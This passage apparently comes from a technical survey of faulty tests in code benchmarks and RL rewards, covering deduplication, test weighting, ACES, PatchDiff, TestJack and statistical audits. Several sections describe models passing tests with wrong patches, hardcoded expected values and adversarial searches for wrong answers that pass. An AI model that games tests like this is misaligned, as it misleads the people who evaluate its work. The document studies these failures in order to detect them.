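| Faulty test | Program | Ten tests | Four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Correct | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| D | Wrong on A, and gives the wrong output expected for D | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| All seven copies of A | Correct | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| All seven copies of A | Wrong on everything, but gives the wrong outputs expected for A | 0.70 | 0.25 |

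If the test for D is wrong, deduplication raises its weight from 1/10 to 1/4, and the correct program goes from a clear lead to a tie with a program that gets two behaviours wrong. If the seven copies are wrong, deduplication cuts their combined weight from 7/10 to 1/4, and the correct program goes from well behind to well ahead.

Sun and colleagues show in their analysis of ACES that, with partial credit, the average difference in score between correct and wrong programs is the weighted average of the tests' discriminative power. A test's discriminative power is J for that test alone. The weighted average has the same role as J under all-or-nothing scoring. If each sound test has a power of +0.5 and each faulty one −0.5, deduplication lowers the average from 0.4 to 0.25 when D is faulty, and raises it from −0.2 to 0.25 when the seven copies are faulty.

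Faulty copies are probably common in generated suites, because a model that misreads the task will tend to repeat the mistake in every test of that behaviour. But if only one of the seven copies has a wrong expected output, comparing it with the other six can reveal the error. Keeping one copy at random would have a one-in-seven chance of keeping the faulty one and discarding the six correct copies that could expose it.

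### Counting independent tests

Real test suites rarely contain exact copies of a test. More often, two tests use different inputs but fail the same programs. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this redundancy with the rank of the pass matrix. Its matrix includes only wrong programs and records a failure as 1 and a pass as 0.

The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a sum of multiples of the others. In the ten-test suite, the seven columns for A are identical if the copies always agree, so the rank is at most four. Adding more such copies doesn't raise this limit.

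The rank also limits how many tests are needed. If we choose as many independent columns as the rank allows, every other column is a combination of them, so two programs with the same results on the chosen tests have the same results on the whole suite. In particular, a program that passes all the chosen tests passes the whole suite, so the chosen tests catch every wrong program in the matrix that the whole suite catches.

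The rank is an upper limit on the number of tests needed to catch every wrong program. Suppose one wrong program fails only the first of three tests, another fails the first and second, and another fails the first and third. The rank is three, but the first test alone catches all three programs. Partial credit would still require the other two tests to tell the programs apart.

The rank also depends on which programs are in the matrix. In the median example, programs A, B and C all pass both [5] and [9, 1, 5, 3, 7], so these two tests look like duplicates. But a program that always returns the first element passes [5] and fails the longer list, so deleting the longer list as redundant would have removed a useful test.

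Luo and colleagues apply the same idea to incorrect programs. Researchers often judge a test generator by the share of incorrect programs its tests catch, which implicitly gives common mistakes more weight. If 90 of 100 incorrect programs contain the same obvious error, a generator whose tests catch only that error scores 90%.

To avoid this, they built TC-Bench from contest submissions as follows.

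1. They dropped problems with a test that every wrong program failed, since that one test would earn full marks.
2. They dropped programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, because almost any suite would catch them.
3. They dropped problems whose remaining matrix had a rank below five.
4. For each remaining problem, they chose as many wrong programs as the rank, with no program's results a combination of the others'. Many such selections exist, so a search program swapped programs in and out to find one whose members failed as few of the same tests as possible.

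The finished benchmark has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, or about 11 per problem. By the argument above, about 11 well-chosen official tests per problem would catch all of them.

Even the best test generators that Luo and colleagues tried caught only about 60% of the selected programs. The selection deliberately removed easy and repeated mistakes, which may make up most of the wrong answers that models write, so the result doesn't mean that generated tests accept 40% of all wrong programs from models.

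### Removing tests and measuring the loss

A simpler way to measure redundancy is to delete tests and see how many more wrong programs pass. He et al. did this for 500 problems from the contest site AtCoder, randomly deleting tests from both the official suites and their own HardTests suites. They measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. Removing 60% of the tests lowered precision by 0.63% for the official suites and by 5.94% for HardTests.

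The official suites are evidently more redundant, which is partly a strength because losing one of several tests that catch the same mistake does little harm. HardTests averages 39 tests per problem, so removing 60% leaves about 16. The removed tests may include a rare worst-case input that is the only one to expose a slow program.

He et al. argue that some redundancy is acceptable because it adds little time. Their grader stops at the first failed test, and checking a program takes 5.1 seconds on average, far less than generating it and updating the model. That argument holds for the all-or-nothing reward they used. With a partial-credit reward, the grader has to run every test to count the passes, and redundant tests would also change what the model learns.

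Random deletion shows how redundant a suite is, but it's a wasteful way to shrink one. Ye, Liu and colleagues describe a more selective method in *Themis*. Their system generated an average of about 107 tests per problem in the TACO collection, and running them all throughout training would have taken too much compute. They therefore had models of different sizes write flawed solutions, imitating programmers of different skill levels. A beginner, for example, might write a program whose running time grows with the square of the input size, where an expert might write a faster one. The researchers kept the tests that exposed these errors, along with the longest and shortest inputs, and filled the remaining places at random.

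The reduced suites had about 20 tests per problem, a fifth of the original number. With DeepSeek-R1 as the test writer, the full suites caught 95.6% of flawed solutions and the reduced ones caught 94.7%. Ye and colleagues tried 11 models as test writers, and the share caught fell by between 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points across them. They had also tried choosing tests by how much of the code each test ran, but found this ineffective for contest problems. Liu and colleagues had a similar result when they shrank the enlarged HumanEval suite.

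The small loss may be an underestimate, because Ye and colleagues used the same method to generate the flawed solutions for the evaluation and the ones that guided the reduction. Tests that catch one batch of simulated mistakes should do well on another, but a model in training might make mistakes that none of the simulated programmers made.

Ye and colleagues used the reduced suites to train four 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. These models scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher on average across three benchmarks than the same models trained on TACO's own tests. (One model's printed average is higher than its individual scores imply.) The gain suggests that the reduced suites are useful rewards, but it doesn't show that reduction is harmless, because they trained no model on the full suites for comparison.

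### Merging tests in ProgramBench

Deduplication matters most for benchmarks with very large tasks, where few models pass every test and most of the information is in the partial scores. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, is one of these. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, it has 200 tasks, each based on an open-source command-line program, from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. An agent gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way.

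An agent that could read the source code wrote ProgramBench's tests. Each test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, but the benchmark also records the fraction of tests that pass.

In describing its own benchmark of 50 tasks of the same kind, Vetto lists test duplication among the problems it wanted to avoid. Its method makes duplicates likely, because five models explore each program in up to 15 separate attempts, and several attempts will often test the same option. Vetto says it therefore merges tests of "repeated or subsumed behavior" before scoring, so that extra attempts broaden the suite instead of adding credit for the same behavior. The merging involves people, agents and fixed checks.

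A test is subsumed if every program that fails it also fails some other test. Suppose one test checks that a file converter runs without crashing, and another checks its exact output for the same file. A converter that crashes fails both, so the first test is subsumed. Removing it doesn't change any all-or-nothing verdict, but it does change partial credit. With both tests, a converter that runs and prints the wrong output gets half credit, and with only the second it gets none. For a model in training, that half credit could be the first sign of progress. Removing subsumed tests therefore takes more care than removing exact copies, which never distinguish programs that the original test doesn't.

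Critics of the original ProgramBench have focused on a different flaw. The post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* describes a task based on seqtk, a tool for biological sequence data, whose tests cover two subcommands that the agent's documentation doesn't mention. An agent could find them only by guessing their names. Failing one such test is enough to keep a task from counting as resolved.

Duplicate tests can change whether ProgramBench counts a task as "almost resolved", which requires 95% of the tests to pass. Suppose a suite has 100 tests and six of them check the same undocumented subcommand. An agent that fails only those six passes 94% and misses the 95% threshold. If a single test replaced the six, the same agent would pass 94 of 95 tests, or 98.9%, and the task would count as almost resolved.

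The post proposes weighting the tests as a remedy, with perhaps 100 for a very important test and 1 for a test of a little-used, poorly documented feature. A few unfair tests would then hardly affect the score. But somebody has to decide which tests are important, and a developer who sets the weights after seeing models' results could favour one model. A commenter on the post raises a related objection to thresholds and asks for the full distribution of tests passed.

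Another comment points out that many tests are marked "gold_fail", which apparently means that the original program fails them. One task has 79 such tests, about 10% of the total. The benchmark ignores these tests, so they don't lower anyone's score, but they suggest that the test-writing agent made many mistakes, some of which may have got through the filter.

### Weighting tests by their agreement with each other

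Weights can also reflect how reliable each test is. Judging a test's reliability seems to require knowing which programs are correct, but finding that out requires reliable tests. ACES, the system from Sun and colleagues, avoids this circularity by comparing the tests with each other, using only the pass matrix.

1. A model writes many programs and many tests for a problem (about 200 and 500 in the main experiments). Every program runs on every test, and ACES drops tests that all programs pass or all fail.
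2. ACES sets one test aside and ranks the programs by how many of the remaining tests they pass.
3. It takes every possible pair of a program that passed the set-aside test and one that failed it, and calculates how often the one that passed ranks higher. A tie counts as half.
4. It subtracts 0.5 from this share, since 0.5 is what an unrelated test would get, and multiplies the result by p(1 − p), where p is the share of programs that pass the test. A negative result becomes zero. This is the test's weight.
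5. After doing this for every test, it scores each program by the total weight of the tests it passes.

The multiplication in step 4 corrects a distortion. Let π be the share of programs that are correct, δ the test's discriminative power, and A the chance that the remaining tests rank a random correct program above a random wrong one. Sun and colleagues prove that the expected value of the share in step 3, minus 0.5, is

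π(1 − π) / (p(1 − p)) · (A − 0.5) · δ.

When one program in the pair is correct and the other wrong, the remaining tests favour the correct one with probability A. When both are correct or both wrong, the tests favour neither on average. The result therefore depends on how much more often the program that passed is the correct one than the program that failed, and this difference equals π(1 − π)δ / (p(1 − p)). Multiplying by p(1 − p) leaves δ times a factor that is nearly the same for every test.

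The sign is right only if A is above 0.5, meaning that the remaining tests are better than chance as a group. To guarantee this, Sun and colleagues assume that the average discriminative power exceeds 2√(ln 2 / m), where m is the number of tests. This threshold is 0.53 for ten tests but only 0.07 for 500, so many of the tests in the larger set can be misleading.

The median example does not meet this condition. After ACES drops the two tests that all three programs pass, only [3, 1, 2] and the faulty [1, 2, 3, 4] remain, with an average discriminative power of −0.25. Each test conflicts with the other's ranking, so both get a weight of zero and ACES has no tests left to rank the programs with.

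In the main experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote both the programs and the tests. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct. Sun and colleagues also tested a second version of ACES, which starts with equal weights and adjusts them repeatedly as the ranking improves.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | ACES, one calculation | ACES, repeated adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80.5% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
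| HumanEval, graded with EvalPlus tests | 69.5% | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| MBPP | 68.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |

Repeated adjustment gained six problems over equal weights on HumanEval and 16 on MBPP. Its settings also differed between benchmarks, which may have helped it. Still, both versions did better than equal weights on all three benchmarks.

ACES is much better at keeping good tests than at removing bad ones. It gave positive weight to at least 94.8% of the informative tests. On MBPP, 26.3% of the tests were misleading, and about two thirds of those (17.3% of all tests) still got positive weight. On HumanEval, about half of the misleading tests did. Sun and colleagues note that most of these errors involved tests with a discriminative power close to zero, which do little harm.

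Duplicates are a more serious problem for this method. The proof assumes that a program's results on different tests are independent, given whether the program is correct. Copies break this assumption completely. Take the suite with seven faulty copies of the test for A, and suppose the only two programs are a correct one and one that passes just the faulty tests. When ACES sets one copy aside, the other six still rank the wrong program first, so the copy appears reliable and gets the maximum weight. When ACES sets aside the sound test for B, that test conflicts with the majority and gets no weight, so all of the weight goes to the faulty tests.

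Merging the copies before weighting the tests leaves three sound tests and one faulty test, and ACES then gives the faulty test a weight of zero. The order of the two steps therefore matters. Agreement among tests is evidence of reliability only if the tests could have disagreed. Tests from the same model are likely to be correlated, because they can share one misreading of the task, but Sun and colleagues leave correlated tests to future work.

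### Diverse tests and a smaller reward for partial success

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, give all tests equal weight but try to make the tests more varied. Their system, RobustTests, has a language model write faulty programs and keeps those that pass some but not all of the original tests, limited to one program for each pattern of passes and failures. It then prompts the model to write new tests that these programs would fail.

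RobustTests chooses tests by recording which faulty programs each one catches, grouping tests with similar records, and taking tests from each group in turn. In the ten-test suite, the seven copies for A would fall into one group, so a suite of four would have one test for each behaviour. The grouping serves as deduplication and, like the rank, depends on the programs in the pool.

RobustTests also changes the reward. A program that passes every test earns 1.1, one that passes none earns −0.1, and any other program earns 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes. Zhang and colleagues call this a dense reward. The table applies it to programs P and Q from the ten-test suite, in a group with one program that passes every test.

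| Reward | Advantage of P | Advantage of Q | Advantage of the complete program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tests passed | +0.12 | −1.28 | +1.16 |
| Dense reward | −0.67 | −0.75 | +1.41 |
| All-or-nothing | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |

With the plain fraction, the seven copies give P a positive advantage, although P gets three of the four behaviours wrong. With the dense reward, P and Q receive similar rewards, both well below the complete program's, so the hidden weight hardly matters.

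This protection disappears when no program passes every test. If P and Q are the only rollouts, their rewards are 0.07 and 0.03, and GRPO divides each reward's small difference from the mean by an equally small standard deviation. P gets an advantage of +1 and Q gets −1, as with the plain fraction. Hard tasks produce many groups like this, so the dense reward works best on a suite without duplicates.

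The dense reward also gives only limited help to correct programs that a faulty test rejects. A program that passes 39 of 40 tests earns about 0.10, compared with 1.10 for passing all 40. This ranks it above programs that fail more tests, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would score them the same. But if another rollout passes every test, the rejected program will usually still get a negative advantage.

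Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 contest problems with roughly 40 tests each, and compared the two rewards on LiveCodeBench.

| Training tests | All-or-nothing reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| RobustTests | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| RobustTests without the check for invalid inputs | 66.0 | 67.2 |

The dense reward helped most (1.2 points) when the tests were least reliable, which fits the idea that it softens the effect of faulty tests. But all three gains are small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The choice of tests seems to matter at least as much as the type of reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, RobustTests without the grouping step scored 66.8, one point below the full version.

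The check for invalid inputs rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the accepted tests by hand and found that about 10% were still invalid. If the invalid tests were distributed randomly, 98.5% of problems with 40 tests would have at least one. The model evidently passed many complete suites, so the invalid tests must either be concentrated in certain problems or often accept correct programs anyway.

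### Wrong labels that apply to the whole group

With partial credit, a wrong expected output sometimes cancels out when GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, because it is the same for every rollout. Suppose one of ten tests expects an output that no rollout gives. All rollouts fail that test, so the other nine determine which ones score above average. A correct program scores 0.9 instead of 1.0, and a program that fails one other test scores 0.8 instead of 0.9. The difference is still 0.1, so the better program still gets the higher reward, although the suite has lost one useful test.

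The errors no longer cancel once some rollouts produce the test's incorrect expected output. A program whose only bug produces that output then scores 1.0, while a correct program scores 0.9. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an error is harmful even if no rollout matches it, because every rollout then fails.

How often rollouts match a wrong label depends on where the label came from. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models for programming contests entirely on generated tasks, solutions and tests, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. They had no trusted solutions, so they ran several model-written programs on each test input and used the most common output as the expected output.

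This vote is usually right. With eight programs per problem, it gave the correct output 94.7% of the time on TACO problems. In a human audit of 150 of the generated tasks, the figure was 87.3%. When the vote is wrong, the expected output is a mistake that several of the programs made. Suppose eight programs vote on the median of [1, 2, 3, 4], and five of them return the upper middle element. The expected output becomes 3. This is the same faulty test as in the median example, and it rewards program B over program A.

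A model in training is quite likely to make the same common mistake. Wu and colleagues first trained X-Coder to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen3, the two large models that also wrote the voting programs. X-Coder may therefore have learned some of the bugs that produced the wrong labels.

Wrong votes also tend to cluster. If five of the eight programs mishandle lists of even length, every test with such a list may get a wrong label, like the seven faulty copies. Plesner and colleagues found more reassuring results for errors shared by a whole group, but those errors were random, whereas these are permanent and all in the same direction.

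Wu and colleagues also weight the tests, but only to choose the best solution for each task, not to calculate the reward. Tests of boundary cases, stress tests and tests with large input files count for more. The program with the highest weighted score then has to do well on a separate half of the tests, where all tests count equally.

Weighting by difficulty makes sense if the labels are right, because easy tests rarely separate a good program from a mediocre one. But the voting programs are also most likely to be wrong on difficult inputs, so weighting by difficulty may give the most weight to the least reliable labels. The unweighted second half offers some protection, but its labels come from the same vote. Wu and colleagues also discarded about 36.9% of tasks because GPT-5 failed every attempt at them, which probably removed many tasks with badly wrong labels along with some that were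 only hard.

### Weights between benchmarks

The same problem arises when someone averages several benchmarks into one index. Suppose an index gives equal weight to three benchmarks, two of which test repository repairs and one of which tests command-line work. Model P scores 70 on both repair benchmarks and 50 on the command-line benchmark. Model Q scores 62 on both repair benchmarks and 64 on the command-line benchmark. P leads 63.3 to 62.7. If the two repair benchmarks count as one, Q leads 63 to 60.

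A benchmark's effective weight in an index can also differ from its stated weight. If error rates are the same for every model, flawed tests multiply the differences between scores by J, which is about 0.68 for SWE-bench Pro by Datacurve's estimate. In an equally weighted index, that benchmark would influence the ranking about two thirds as much as one with perfect tests. Repairing its tests would increase its influence even if the stated weights stayed the same.

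If one model leads on every benchmark, it ranks first with any set of positive weights. Otherwise the choice of weights can decide the winner, so it helps to know the weight at which the lead changes. In this example, P leads only if repository repairs count for more than about 64% of the index. When two of three equally weighted benchmarks test repairs, repairs count for 67%, which is just enough to put P ahead.

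## How flawed tests are found

Merging or reweighting tests can limit the harm a flawed test does, but someone still has to find it. Detection methods differ in what they require and which errors they can find.

| Method | What it needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reference repeatedly | The reference solution | Broken and unstable tests |
| Run wrong solutions | Known wrong programs, or altered copies of the reference | Suites that accept wrong code |
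| Read the task files | The prompt, reference and tests | Contradictions and unstated requirements |
| Compare behaviour on new inputs | The reference and a candidate solution | Candidates that may have passed wrongly |
| Audit each passing run | The prompt, the reference and the run | Passing runs that violate the prompt |
| Compare results across models | Results from dozens of models | Questions on which weak models do better than strong ones |

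### Running solutions known to be right or wrong

The easiest check is to run the reference solution on its own tests. If it fails, then the test, the reference solution or the software environment is broken. Rajan had to drop one of his first 50 tasks, django-11206, because its reference solution did not pass in his set-up. Repeating the run also finds unstable tests, but it takes many repeats. A test that fails at random one time in 20 has a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row.

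This check can't find a test that is too strict. The pylint test that imports `get_annotation` passes every time with the reference, because the reference defines that function.

Testers find weak test suites by running programs that should fail. Contest sites have many wrong submissions, but most other benchmarks have none, so testers make small changes to a correct program and check whether any test fails, a method called mutation testing. In the median example, replacing the mean of the two middle values with the upper one turns program A into program B. The three odd-length tests still pass, so they evidently don't check that step. However, some changes don't affect what a program does, so a change that passes every test doesn't always mean the suite is weak.

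The same idea works on a program's output. Rajan altered the reference's outputs on a set of science tasks and found a kind of loose grading that his attacks had missed. In these attacks, which are another way to expose weak tests, a model searches for wrong answers that pass.

### Reading the task files

A person or a language model can also look for contradictions between the parts of a task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which gives a model the prompt, the reference solution, the grading script and the description of the software environment. In a single call, the model works out what the prompt asks for, checks the other parts against that, and merges findings that the same fix would resolve.

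BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. ScienceAgentBench is a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review. One prompt requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grading script checks for the name "Foscarnet", so an answer in the required format fails. Another prompt names one data file, while the reference solution reads a different one.

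The 12 defects don't show how many others BenchGuard missed. Its misses are easier to estimate on BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, because experts had separately revised 17 of the 50 tasks that Tu and colleagues used, addressing 24 distinct issues. Five models together identified 20 of these issues, while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13.

Pooling five models also produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or matters of taste. Sorting through the ones that didn't match the experts' revisions took less than an hour and left five more problems that looked real. In one, the prompt asks for all genes that differ significantly between two groups, but the reference silently leaves out two samples. This problem was in all five models' findings but not in the experts' revision.

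BenchGuard's models only read the files. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) presents ABA, an auditing agent that can also run code and inspect the software environment, much like the agents OpenAI used on SWE-bench Pro. ABA audited 168 benchmarks, compared with two in BenchGuard's main experiments. According to Rajan, it flagged over a quarter of the tasks as suspect, though the share that are actually broken may differ.

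### PatchDiff and differential testing

Differential testing runs a candidate solution and the reference solution on new inputs and looks for differences in behaviour. Wang, Pradel and Liu used it in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) to examine 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so they first ran all the other tests in each project too. This exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%) without any new tests.

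Their system, PatchDiff, then looked for further differences:

1. It skips patches that are identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests and records which functions they call on the way to the changed code. It picks up to ten of these functions, preferring those closest to the change.
3. GPT-4o mini reads both patches and writes tests for each function that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. If a test fails with both, the model gets two chances to repair it so that it passes with the gold patch.
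4. Each remaining test runs 20 times with each patch. PatchDiff keeps it if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

The last step doesn't remove every unstable test. A test that fails at random one time in 20, whichever patch is in place, has a 46% chance of meeting the condition.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all of the project's own tests. Wang and colleagues could try two general-purpose test generators on 133 patches. The generators found no differences, partly because they often failed to produce any tests.

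As with the patches Rajan examined, a difference from the gold patch isn't necessarily a fault, and sometimes the gold patch is wrong. In one SymPy task, a function that turns Python objects into code leaves out the comma that a one-element tuple needs. The gold patch adds a comma to every tuple, so it writes an empty tuple as `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. PatchDiff flagged an agent's patch that left the comma out for empty tuples.

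Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51, even though they had the issue, both patches and the tests. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 had already failed the project's other tests. The other 11 were among the 66 sampled patches that only PatchDiff had caught.

From this sample, they estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about six points. The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, so the true share could be considerably higher. It also assumes the 77 are typical, so *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports only the direct counts.

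Treating every difference as an error would also distort comparisons between agents. One of the three agents led another by 7.2 points on the original tests. Without the flagged patches, its lead would shrink to 2.2 points, but nobody knows how much of that change reflects real errors.

### TestJack's audit of passing runs

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine whether a difference breaks something the task required, a question PatchDiff leaves to people. Its system, TestJack, takes the requirements from the prompt and uses the reference only to check that each new test is correct. For every run that passed the benchmark's tests, it takes these steps:

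1. An agent based on GPT-5.5 sets up three copies of the project: one with the model's patch, one with the reference and one with neither. The third copy shows which official tests pass without any fix and therefore say nothing about the patch.
2. The agent splits the prompt into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests check.
3. It looks for likely faults, such as code in the patch that the official tests never run or expected values written directly into the program.
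4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test of the requirement that the patch may violate. The test must pass on the reference and fail on the patch.
5. A second agent compares the test with the prompt, without using the reference to infer requirements, and rejects the test if it demands something the prompt doesn't ask for.

A run that fails at least one accepted test counts as refuted. But if the prompt only implies a requirement and more than half of the models usually miss it, TestJack attributes the failure to the prompt and doesn't count it against the run.

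In one SWE-bench Pro task, the music server Navidrome must track the image files for each album, and the prompt explicitly requires a new database column for them. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch added the field to the program but never created the column, so the program could not store the data. The patch passed because the only new check in the official tests was whether a folder scan found `cover.jpg`. The test from TestJack created a database and checked for the column.

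Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%).

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

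DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refutations. On the other four benchmarks together, TestJack refuted 18.6% of the passing runs.

The audit doesn't show whether the ranking of models changed, because Yao and colleagues report results only by benchmark. They ran only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The DeepSWE runs came from several models, so breaking those results down by model could show whether their ranking changed.

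Estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong vary widely, even for SWE-bench Verified. TestJack's estimate is 7.6%, PatchDiff's is about 11%, and SWE-ABS's strengthened tests rejected 19.8%. These estimates are based on patches from different agents, so the differences don't show which method is too strict or too lenient.

A single violated requirement refutes a run, even if the violation is minor. In one DeepSWE task, for example, the prompt allowed sending secure cookies only over HTTPS, but a patch also sent them over `wss`, an encrypted connection for live data. This strictness may partly explain why TestJack found so many more errors in DeepSWE runs than Rajan's reviewers did.

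Yao and colleagues present each refutation as based on a test that anyone can rerun. The test shows that the patch and the reference behave differently, but a language model decides whether the prompt requires the reference's behaviour, a decision that PatchDiff's human reviewers found hard.

TestJack also has a cheaper version, which audits up to three runs per task in depth and applies the resulting tests to all the other runs. On the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues tried it, it cost 84.6% less than the full audit and caught 72.4% of the runs that the full audit had refuted. But it refuted 63.6% of all passing runs, compared with 43.2% for the full audit, and only about half of its refutations matched the full audit's.

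They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague prompts. One DeepSWE task concerns a program that monitors websites and declares a site recovered after a set number of successful checks. When two checks were needed, all seven audited runs reported two successes on recovery. The reference solution resets its counter before reporting, so it reports zero. The prompt doesn't specify which number is right, and TestJack's exception excused the seven runs. Under the same exception, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts were unclear about at least one requirement. The exception can also excuse real mistakes, because most models may skip a requirement that is clear.

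When Yao and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to the same runs, its tests caught only 9.9% of the ones TestJack's full audit had refuted. SWE-ABS writes its tests before it has any model's work to analyze, so it has to predict where models will go wrong. The comparison favors TestJack, though, because TestJack's own verdicts serve as the standard.

### Statistical flags

If many models have already taken a benchmark, their results can point to suspicious questions without anyone reading them. On a sound question, strong models should do better than weak ones. Suppose five models take a test and get these results.

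| Model | Score on the other questions | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 90% | right | wrong | wrong |
| W | 80% | right | wrong | wrong |
| X | 70% | right | right | wrong |
| Y | 60% | wrong | right | wrong |
| Z | 50% | wrong | right | wrong |
| Correlation with the score | | +0.87 | −0.87 | undefined |

The results for question 1 are normal. On question 2, the two best models fail and the weaker ones succeed, so its answer key or grading is worth checking. Question 3 may be just as flawed, but its correlation is undefined because every model fails it.

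Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, explain why the correlation should be positive. Anyone who sums up a model by its average score implicitly assumes that a single ability, θ, determines how well it does. Under that assumption, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ)),

where zⱼ is the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, which comes from research on human exams. The chance rises with ability on every question, so across a group of models, success on one question should go with success on the others. If a benchmark mixes unrelated skills, however, a perfectly good question can have a negative correlation with the rest.

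Truong and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks, with results from 40 to 91 models on each. For each question, they averaged the correlations between its results and those of every other question, then gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. The experts confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 (84%) on the benchmark where the method worked best, and in a smaller share on the others.

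One flagged question from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question itself writes prices with two decimals. Mistakes like this can greatly lower a strong model's ranking. Truong and colleagues note that an earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest.

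Once the results exist, the calculation takes about a minute per benchmark. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes and add little information. Few people could afford that many runs on a benchmark where each attempt takes an agent hours. ACES, the system that weights tests by their agreement, applies a similar idea within one task, using generated programs instead of models.

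### People, model judges and execution

The reported costs differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

| Method | Cost | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard with five models | $14.38 for 50 tasks, or $0.29 each | Identified 20 of 24 issues that experts had found |
| Rajan's differential tests on SWE-smith | $45.88 for 876 patches, or $0.05 each | Model reviewers judged 60 of 169 relevant differences to be errors |
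| TestJack, full audit | About $26,000 for 2,931 runs, or $9 each | None from independent labels |
| TestJack, cheaper version | $4,037 for the same runs, or $1.40 each | About half of its refutations match the full audit's |
| Statistical flags | A minute of computing, if results exist | Experts confirmed up to 42 of 50 flags |

The accuracy figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The dollar amounts include model calls but not people's time or, in Rajan's case, a few hours of computing. The full audit's cost is calculated from the cheaper version's reported saving.

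Model judges are unreliable at predicting what code will do. Rajan had a judge predict whether newly written tests would catch particular wrong patches, then ran the tests. The judge predicted a catch in 61 cases where running the tests could confirm or refute it, and it was wrong in 30 of them. He also cites a study in which a model judge recognised malicious patches to SWE-bench Verified tasks with 55.4% accuracy, slightly better than chance.

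Judges do better when they are given the evidence they need. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, given the answer key and several models' answers. About 30 of the questions were flawed, nearly all because the grading program had rejected a correct answer in an unexpected format. Noticing that "$7.00" equals "$7" is much easier than tracing a patch through a large project. Truong and colleagues report a precision of 98%, but that exact figure isn't possible with only 30 flawed questions, so it probably means that o1 classified 98 of the 100 correctly.

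Running a program is an easy way to find out how it behaves on a given input, but it doesn't show what the program should do. People judge that better than models mainly when the prompt is clear. People are also slow. According to Rajan, Scale AI's engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro V2, or about half an hour for each of the 731 tasks, including repairs. They can also overlook things, especially in tasks they wrote themselves. Tu and colleagues think benchmark authors see their own choices as obvious and so don't notice that the prompt omits them.

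### What the methods miss

Any method that uses the reference as its standard will miss the reference's own mistakes. TestJack discards every new test that the reference fails, and PatchDiff has a model rewrite such tests until the reference passes. Suppose the reference for the median task returned the upper middle element for lists of even length. TestJack might well write a test that expects 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4], but it would then discard it. BenchGuard could catch the mistake because it compares the reference with the prompt. Zhang's comparison of two test suites could also reveal it.

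Statistical flags miss a different set of tasks, as question 3 illustrates. A correlation check would never flag the pylint task that no leading submission passed, or a task whose tests accept everything. Someone has to look at those tasks separately.

The errors an audit finds also depend on which runs it examines. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find false passes. TestJack examines only passing runs, so it can lower a score but never raise it. Its corrected score of 36.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro leaves out every correct patch that the official tests rejected. Datacurve estimates that those tests reject 24% of correct patches. If that rate held for these runs, the model's true score would be 0.364 / 0.76, or about 48%, which is closer to the original 51.4% than to TestJack's 36.4%.

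## How flawed tests are repaired, and how errors are corrected without repair

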